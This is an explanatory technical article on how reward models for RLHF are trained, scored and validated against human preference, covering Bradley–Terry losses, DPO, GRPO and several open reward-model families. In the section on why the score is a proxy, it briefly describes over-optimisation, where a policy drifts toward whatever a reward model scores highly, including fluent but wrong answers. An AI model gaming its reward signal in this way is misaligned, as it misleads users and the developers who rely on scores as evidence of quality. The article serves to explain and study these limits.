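# Reward models as proxies for human preference: how their scores are validated and where the checks fall short

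## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. A language model in training produces far more answers than anyone could read, so developers ask people to choose between answers in a limited set, train a reward model to predict those choices, and rely on its scores for the rest.

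Most reward models serve a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train a model that summarises Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general requests, and the result was OpenAI's InstructGPT. Both projects began with a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written answers, and then went through the same steps:

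1. People compare answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that the person preferred (the chosen answer) and the one that lost (the rejected answer). A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.
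2. Developers fit the reward model to those pairs.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a further set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's policy trained on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all.

Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this roughly once a week at Anthropic.

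### From choices to scores

People supply choices, but the policy needs numbers to train on. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives it from one assumption: every answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks answer 1 over answer 2 is answer 1's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

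$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers. The scores enter only through their difference, which is the margin. (People who disagree about a pair count, in this formula, as noise around one shared scale.)

To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. They then adjust the whole thing to make the observed choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all preference pairs, with $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one:

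$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the same prompt at 2.3 and 1.2. The margin is 1.1, and $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, so the formula gives 1/1.33, or a 75% chance that a person would prefer the first answer. The loss on this pair is 0.29 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.39 if they preferred the second.

| Margin | Implied chance of being preferred | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
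|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

For each pair, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score margin equals the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome. A margin of 3 in the right direction gives a gradient of about 0.05, while the same margin in the wrong direction gives about 0.95. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally therefore have the most influence on training.

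The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers overlap heavily, because each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

A margin of 1.1 predicts a 75% preference rate, but the actual rate may differ. Researchers can test the prediction by sorting held-out pairs by margin and counting how often people preferred the higher-scored response. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness followed the predicted curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scored response somewhat more often than the margins implied. The same curve underlies Elo ratings in chess, and a margin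 of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Add 10 to both scores in the example. They become 12.3 and 11.2, the margin is still 1.1, the chance is still 75%, and the loss on the pair has not moved. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

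In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a term $f(x)$. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, so collecting more preference pairs cannot distinguish them.

The training data only compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine the offset between one prompt's scores and another's. If the two answers to a second prompt score −4.0 and −5.1, both score lower than the answers to the first prompt. Adding 10 to every score for the second prompt would put both higher without changing any prediction about what people choose. In a real network the offsets are presumably not random, since all prompts share the same weights, but whatever they reflect is a by-product of training.

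Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. This changes every score by the same constant, so the offsets between prompts remain. A rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 2" is therefore suspect, because it may select for certain prompts instead of good answers. Comparing the average scores of two policies is safe if both answer the same prompts, because the offsets cancel, leaving the average difference in score between their answers to the same prompt.

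The preference data do constrain the scale of the scores, because doubling every score would widen the margin from 1.1 to 2.2 and raise the predicted probability of preference from 75% to 90%.

### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and DPO

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran 113 reward models this way on 16 answers per prompt. Only the order of scores within one prompt matters, so their offset and scale have no effect. Each reply takes n times as much computation to generate.

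Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Lambert describes the loop: the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, a frozen copy of the original model supplies a reference point, and the algorithm updates the policy's weights. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

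The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$ over the prompts in $D$. The second is a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the frozen copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The divergence equals the average of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over answers that the policy writes. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as at the start contributes log 20, or about 3, which at $\beta = 0.05$ lowers the reward by about 0.15 points. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind on which the reward model trained.

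This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the scores do to the policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a margin of 1.1 triples the odds of the better answer against the worse one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same margin multiplies them by nine. A constant added to every score for one prompt again drops out, but multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by c (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

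Comparing values of $\beta$ across projects is therefore not very informative. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) set $\beta$ to zero.

Two algorithms dominate the literature on this kind of training. Both need an estimate of an answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer is than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the expected reward, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the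 group's scores.

If four answers score 2.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.1, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.78, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO suits a reward model trained on comparisons. Doubling the scores also leaves them unchanged. But scores of 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.19 yield the same advantages, even though the reward model gives almost even odds between the top and bottom answers.

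Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in any margin, for the reason already given. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

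$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When human labels run short, though, a reward model can supply them. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers of a new pair. Standard DPO uses only which answer was preferred, so score margins of 0.1 and 3 produce the same label.

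### Scalar, generative and rule-checked rewards

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which take in text and output one number with no explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgement. In the common form, known as LLM-as-a-judge, the prompt contains a request and two answers, with instructions to compare the answers, ignore their order and length, and end with a verdict, which a program then extracts. The judge can also rate one answer at a time.

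*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) turns pairwise verdicts into a training reward. A copy of the model, frozen at the start of training, compares the policy's answers two at a time under a written criterion. An answer's reward under that criterion is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. In a group of eight, an answer that beats six of the other seven gets 0.86. The judge has to compare 28 pairs in such a group, whereas a scalar reward model would need to produce only eight scores.

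A rule-checked reward comes from applying a fixed rule to the policy's output, not from estimating preference. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program compares the policy's final answer with the reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. For code, the program can run tests. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from it.

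Open-ended requests have no reference answer, and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues that no single fixed criterion can capture success on them. Motwani and colleagues cite a figure that puts these requests at 56.4% of real use. Yin and colleagues trained a small model on one set of multi-subject questions, and its win rate on a conversation benchmark reached 35.1% with a verifier and 47.8% with a reward model. Training on chat prompts, which only the reward model could score, raised the win rate to 61.2%.

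### Why the score is a proxy

Even a well-fitted reward model has learned from a particular set of answers. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. That training then moved the policy away from those models, as intended, while the reward model kept scoring the policy's answers. Bai and colleagues therefore trust the calibration curve only for answers that resemble the training data and have scores in the range they tested.

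Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers by hand to a question about how a US presidential election works. One admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other is fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. They considered the honest answer better, but the reward models strongly preferred the wrong one. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data contained only answers written by language models. In reinforcement learning, such an error affects more than one ranking, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including mistakes (the problem of over-optimisation). The score is a proxy because it estimates which answer people would choose, and developers then apply it to answers that nobody has judged.

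## Four families of open-weight reward models

Most open-weight reward models, which anyone can download and run, learned largely from cheaper labels than the human rankings used for InstructGPT's reward model, such as answer keys, GPT-4's ratings and the scores of earlier reward models. Comparing their scores with human judgement therefore tests, in part, whether those labels agree with people.

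Eurus-RM, ArmoRM, URM and the first Skywork-Reward models all date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Skywork-Reward-V2, from 2025, outscored them in its developers' tests. All of these models give an answer a single score, but they differ in how they compute it and whose judgement it reflects.

### Eurus-RM: right and wrong answers

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) built Eurus-RM-7B alongside a set of language models for mathematics, code and logic. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on worked solutions and added a linear layer to output the score.

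About 460,000 of its 803,000 preference pairs come from UltraInteract, which the team built from problems with known solutions. The chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, so nobody has to state a preference. After a wrong attempt, the language model gets feedback from a Python interpreter and from GPT-4, which has the reference answer, and tries again, for up to five turns. These retries produce further pairs. Another 340,000 pairs come from UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4, and 3,000 come from a safety dataset.

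For the UltraInteract pairs, Yuan and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The first term depends only on the margin. The other two push the chosen answer's score above zero and the rejected answer's score below it. Three pairs with the same margin show the effect:

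| Chosen score | Rejected score | Bradley–Terry term | Added terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 1.56 | 1.85 |
| 12.3 | 11.2 | 0.29 | 11.20 | 11.49 |
| 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1.20 |

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but greatly increases the modified loss. Scores on reasoning problems therefore have a fixed zero that separates right from wrong, so comparing them across prompts makes some sense. The chat and safety pairs use only the Bradley–Terry term, which doesn't give their scores a fixed zero.

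The idea came from training policies. When Yuan and colleagues trained their 7B model with DPO, it scored lower on most benchmarks. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, even as the gap between them grew. Two other algorithms raised the rewards of chosen answers and improved the model. The team's explanation is that absolute scores matter more in mathematics, where a problem has few correct answers, than in conversation, where a request has many acceptable ones.

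Three algorithms are weak evidence for that explanation, but the added terms did help the reward model. Removing them lowered its accuracy on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs, from 87.0% to 77.5%, but made almost no difference on Auto-J, another set of comparisons.

### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings and a gate

Turning ratings into preference pairs loses information, since two answers rated 5 and 1 get the same label as two rated 3 and 2. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the ratings in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, truthfulness, code style and safety, and then combines them into one score.

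ArmoRM starts from FsfairX, an earlier Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B. Wang and colleagues froze that network and fitted a linear regression for each attribute, which predicts the attribute's rating from the network's internal state at the end of the answer. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and ignored missing ones. Because the network was frozen, the fitting could run on a CPU.

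The ratings come from eight datasets with different judges. About 200 people in the United States rated the 35,000 examples in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated the 240,000 in UltraFeedback. Because the judges differ, Wang and colleagues kept similar attributes separate, so ArmoRM has one helpfulness rating learned from people and another learned from GPT-4.

Most of the 19 ratings turned out to rise with verbosity. A weighted sum with no negative weights would inherit that tendency, so Wang and colleagues first subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each of the others:

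$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings instead of raw values, and the reference data $\mathcal{D}$ are the UltraFeedback answers. Suppose $\lambda_i$ for helpfulness is 0.6. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.70 and a verbosity of 0.50 drops to 0.40. A terser answer with 0.65 and 0.30 drops only to 0.47, and now ranks first. The condition removes the correlation on average over one dataset, so it can still reappear on other prompts or other models' answers.

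The last component is a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt's internal representation and returns 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.6 on a question about poisons and 0.02 on an algebra problem, a difference of 0.5 in the safety rating changes the score by 0.30 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept the rest of the model frozen.

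This design is attractive because a developer can see which attributes produced a score. That is useful only if the attribute scores measure what their names suggest, but the paper tests the finished model only on RewardBench.

Because its inputs run from 0 to 1, ArmoRM also produces very small margins. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a toolkit for examining the internals of reward models, reports typical margins of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a Skywork model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an unscaled margin of 0.05 would give the higher-scoring response a 51% chance of being preferred. During the gate's training, a learned factor that starts at 100 scales the margins up to a workable size. Anyone who switches between ArmoRM and the Skywork model in reinforcement learning has to retune the KL penalty.

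### URM: a distribution for each attribute

People who rate the same answer often disagree, and a single predicted rating hides this. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (URM; Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts a normal distribution for each attribute's rating, by outputting the mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of the standard deviation $s$. Its training ratings come from HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer that covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

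URM started from existing reward models rather than a plain language model. The better-known version began as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and combines its attribute scores using a gate trained on Skywork's preference pairs. A second version began as FsfairX, which also underlies ArmoRM, and combines the scores using fixed weights.

Lou and colleagues tried two losses. Maximum likelihood makes the observed rating $R$ as probable as possible under the predicted distribution. The alternative draws a random score from that distribution and penalises its squared distance from $R$. Leaving out constants, the expected losses are

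$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} = \log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = (R-\mu)^2 + s^2$$

If the mean is off by 1 point, the likelihood loss is smallest when the spread $s$ is 1, so the model learns a wide distribution where its errors are large. The regression loss is always smallest at $s = 0$. Under regression, the spread shrank to around 0.01, and Lou and colleagues concede that it no longer represents variation in human preference well.

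URM's regression version did better on RewardBench than its likelihood version, and the headline score comes from the regression version. The uncertainty experiments use the likelihood version, so URM's benchmark rank is not evidence that its uncertainty estimates are good.

URM's result is also only weak evidence that predicting distributions helps. Lou and colleagues trained a control with ordinary single-number heads. Both models started from FsfairX, which scored 84.4%. The control reached 88.3% and URM 89.9%, so most of the gain came from further training on HelpSteer2.

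The uncertainty is used to discard scores that the model has little basis for. Lou and colleagues measured it both as the spread within one URM and as the largest gap between the scores of three URMs trained from different random seeds. Both measures were higher on prompts to multiply random numbers than on training examples. This is an easy test, since the two kinds of prompt look nothing alike.

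The training experiments are more informative. In repeated rounds of DPO, training on all of URM's labels made the policy worse, while training on only the half with the lowest uncertainty made it better than a policy trained with a matched reward model. With PPO, the policy beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons when every score counted, and more often when uncertain answers were penalized. GPT-4 judged the comparisons in both cases.

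More recent work calls for calibrated uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that return a lower and an upper bound with each score. These bounds can be converted into bounds on the chance that one response is preferred to another. If two responses score 2.3 and 1.2, each with an uncertainty of ±0.5, the margin lies between 0.1 and 2.1, and the chance that the first is preferred lies between 52% and 89%.

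### Skywork-Reward: 80,000 selected pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, left the architecture alone and worked on the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, two existing chat models, on about 82,000 pairs from public datasets:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four subsets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
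| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People |

Even the last row is not quite a record of preferences, because a rule built its pairs from human labels. People labeled prompts as harmful or harmless and answers as refusals or not. The rule then ranked refusals higher for harmful prompts and lower for harmless ones.

Language models wrote all of Magpie's prompts and answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues then ranked the pairs by the average ArmoRM score of their two answers, and kept the top 30% each in mathematics and coding and the top 10% of everything else.

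ArmoRM often scored answers from Llama 3 8B higher than answers from the 70B models. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every score in the 8B subset and 0.05 from every score in one of the 70B subsets. These corrections are large relative to ArmoRM's usual margins, and only 42 pairs from the 8B subset remained. The corrections changed which pairs entered the dataset but not their labels, which still follow ArmoRM's ranking within each prompt.

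The loss is plain Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives on the 27B model, and none had a higher average on RewardBench, though several came within half a point. Cross-entropy, which consists of the two terms that Eurus-RM adds, without the margin term, scored clearly lowest. It did worst on ordinary chat, which fits Yuan and colleagues' view that absolute scores suit problems with a right answer. A second release, v0.2, dropped about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench.

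### Skywork-Reward-V2: from 40 million pairs to 26 million

The next generation used the same loss with more than 300 times as much data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a pool of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They trained eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed their checks. Over 99% of the pool contains prompts or answers written by language models. (The conference version is titled *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.)

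The first stage covers about a million pairs. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for judging it. Pairs that people then check get gold labels, and pairs that language models judge get silver labels. The v0.2 Skywork pairs serve as the seed, and the following cycle runs eight times:

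1. The team trains a reward model on the silver pairs and tests it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, a search retrieves similar pairs from the unchecked pool. The number depends on $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the search returns eight pairs. Otherwise it returns $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A correct choice with a margin of 1.1, and so a $p$ of 0.75, brings in two new pairs, while a mistake brings in eight.
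3. Several language models judge the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompt as examples. Each model votes repeatedly, and the team merges the results into a silver label. People label some pairs too, which adds to the gold set.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had checked. Language models judge a pair again only if the best model disagrees with its existing label. A filter then keeps the pair only if its original label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or the language models. About 14 million pairs failed this filter. Liu and colleagues returned them to the training data for an experimental 8B model, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, and its benchmark scores rose further.

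People who reviewed a sample of the filter's decisions agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of the swaps it made.

"Human annotation" has an unusual meaning in this project because the annotators had help from language models. They could consult search engines and leading language models, and had to use a search engine for factual claims. For code, they had a language model run the program. Language models also checked many objective pairs in advance and wrote the annotation guidelines. Annotators were not allowed to rely entirely on a language model, and they made the final decision. There were fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. Together, at 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for nine months, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, under half a percent of the final dataset.

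In an experiment on the first cycle, pairs that people had judged unaided raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had the written descriptions and 3.2 when they had the full set of tools. In a related experiment, labelling by language models alone added 0.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial, which seems right, but most of the gain came from people working with tools. The labels probably favour responses that prove correct when checked over those a person would pick at first sight. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences.

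### Shared lineage

These models are closely related:

| Model | Starting point | Links to other reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM | Mistral-7B | Its two main datasets are also in FsfairX's training data |
| ArmoRM | FsfairX | Keeps FsfairX's network unchanged |
| Skywork-Reward | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | ArmoRM labelled 73% of its pairs |
| URM | Skywork-Reward or FsfairX | Inherits the starting model's weights |
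| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 | Rechecked Skywork pairs as seed; FsfairX's data in the first stage |

The pattern extends well beyond these families. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench derived directly or indirectly from the same base model or had trained on very similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

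It also makes agreement among the models weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three reward models are each right on 80% of pairs, and all three score answer A above answer B. If their errors are independent and each answer was equally likely to be better beforehand, the chance that A is better is $0.8^3/(0.8^3 + 0.2^3)$, or 98%. If they always make the same errors, the second and third models add no information, and the chance is still 80%.

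Real models fall somewhere in between. When $n$ models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent models would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between models is 0.5, sixteen models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and if it is 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.2. We can't determine $\rho$ from the family tree, though different base networks presumably lower it somewhat.

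One result suggests that reward models trained on the same preference pairs can share many of their errors. Liu and colleagues filtered a new dataset with the two 2024 Skywork models, which have different base networks but the same training pairs. People agreed with 69% of the labels that the 8B model kept and 72% of those that the 27B model kept. Using both models together gave 71%, no better than the 27B model alone.

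The same problem arises when developers use one reward model to check results obtained with another. For example, a developer might train a policy on Skywork-Reward's scores and then use URM to confirm the improvement, but URM began as a copy of Skywork-Reward.

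## Human preference as the standard of comparison

Reward models that share training data also tend to share errors, so agreement among them can't replace a check against people. Papers usually report that check as agreement with "human preference", a phrase that covers four different standards:

- One rater's choice. A single person compares two answers and picks one, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did while chatting with a model.
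- A majority of raters. Several people judge the same pair, and the label records what most of them chose.
- A crowd's votes in live use. Visitors to a public website judge answers to their own prompts, and researchers pool the votes over thousands of different pairs.
- Expert or verified correctness. Someone with time and reference works checks both answers, or a program compares them with a known solution.

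Which answer in a pair counts as better can depend on which of these standards is used. Suppose a patient asks about a medicine, and one answer is clear and friendly but gives the wrong dose, while the other is clumsy but correct. A hurried rater might pick either. Most raters may well pick the friendly answer, as may the patient, who doesn't know the right dose, but a pharmacist would pick the correct one.

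### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same vendors but without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by labellers left out of its training. All the labellers were judging responses to requests that someone else had written, so they also had to guess what the user wanted.

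Agreement was lower in Anthropic's 2022 data, where Bai and colleagues found that researchers' and crowdworkers' labels matched on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. The team had chosen its crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations and had not filtered them by label accuracy. It also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

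*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes. To check the votes, its developers had Berkeley graduate students relabel 160 of these comparisons, called battles, between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students, whom the paper calls experts, spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with each other on 79.4% to 89.8% of battles, depending on the weaker model, and with the original voters on 72.8% to 83.1%. The developers attributed most of the gap to voters who overlooked factual errors. Disagreement between experts came mostly from prompts with no right answer.

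Those agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the users' votes, 89.4% of one expert's and 86.9% of the other's. If users and experts had picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates but otherwise voted at random, they would have agreed on 73% to 75% of battles, counting every vote as a win or a loss. The observed rates were 72.8% and 77.8%. So the votes may show which model is stronger but be much less reliable evidence of which answer is better in a given battle.

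People's standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The same voters became harsher, so new voters can't fully explain the trend. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. The change in standards is therefore less of a problem for preference pairs, which record only a relative choice, than for ratings or "acceptable" labels pooled from different years.

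Two newer datasets, HREF and HelpSteer3, have several raters per pair. Both are still used to test reward models, for example in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs from 16 screened, native English-speaking graduates, who could declare a tie. A single rater matched the most common verdict of the other three 67.0% of the time, with rates ranging from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data.

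An automatic judge did slightly better than that person, at 69.4%. Lyu and colleagues built it by picking the best method for each type of task on the same data, which inflates its score somewhat, but a single language model given a human-written answer for reference still reached 67.9%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already found that strong language models agreed with people about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

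*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) appears to show far higher agreement. Each of about 40,000 pairs of answers received three to five judgements on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the paper reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more heavily.

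But the team measured agreement after filtering. For each pair, it kept only the three judgements closest to one another, and it dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. If five people answer −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the final label favours the second answer even though two people preferred the first. The filter is partly meant to remove tasks that are too subjective, so the high kappa is weak evidence of how often people agree before filtering. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 after quality control, and about half of all annotations were left out of the final dataset.

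### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If people agree only 73% of the time, no reward model can match all of their labels. To see how well the best one could do, suppose that each rater picks the majority's answer with probability $q$, independently of the others. (The majority here is that of a large pool of raters.) Two raters agree if both pick that answer or both miss it, so their agreement rate $a$ is

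$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For $a = 0.73$, $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single rater's label only about 84% of the time.

The same reasoning can correct a reward model's measured accuracy. If the model picks the majority's answer with probability $m$, and its errors are independent of the rater's, its accuracy $A$ against single labels is

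$$A = mq + (1-m)(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{A + q - 1}{2q - 1}$$

InstructGPT's reward model agreed with the labellers it was trained on 72.4% of the time, which implies that it would pick the majority's answer about 83% of the time. It agreed with new labellers 69.6% of the time, which implies about 79%. An individual labeller picks the majority's answer 84% of the time, so the model was nearly as good a guide to the majority as one labeller. A typical person would score 73% on this data, but a model could score higher.

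The ceiling rises when each label comes from more people. With $q = 0.84$, the majority of three raters matches the majority of the large pool 93% of the time, and the majority of five does so 97% of the time. A reward model that scores 80% against single labels may therefore be better than one that scores 85% against panels of five. After correction for label noise, the first matches the large pool's majority 94% of the time and the second 87%.

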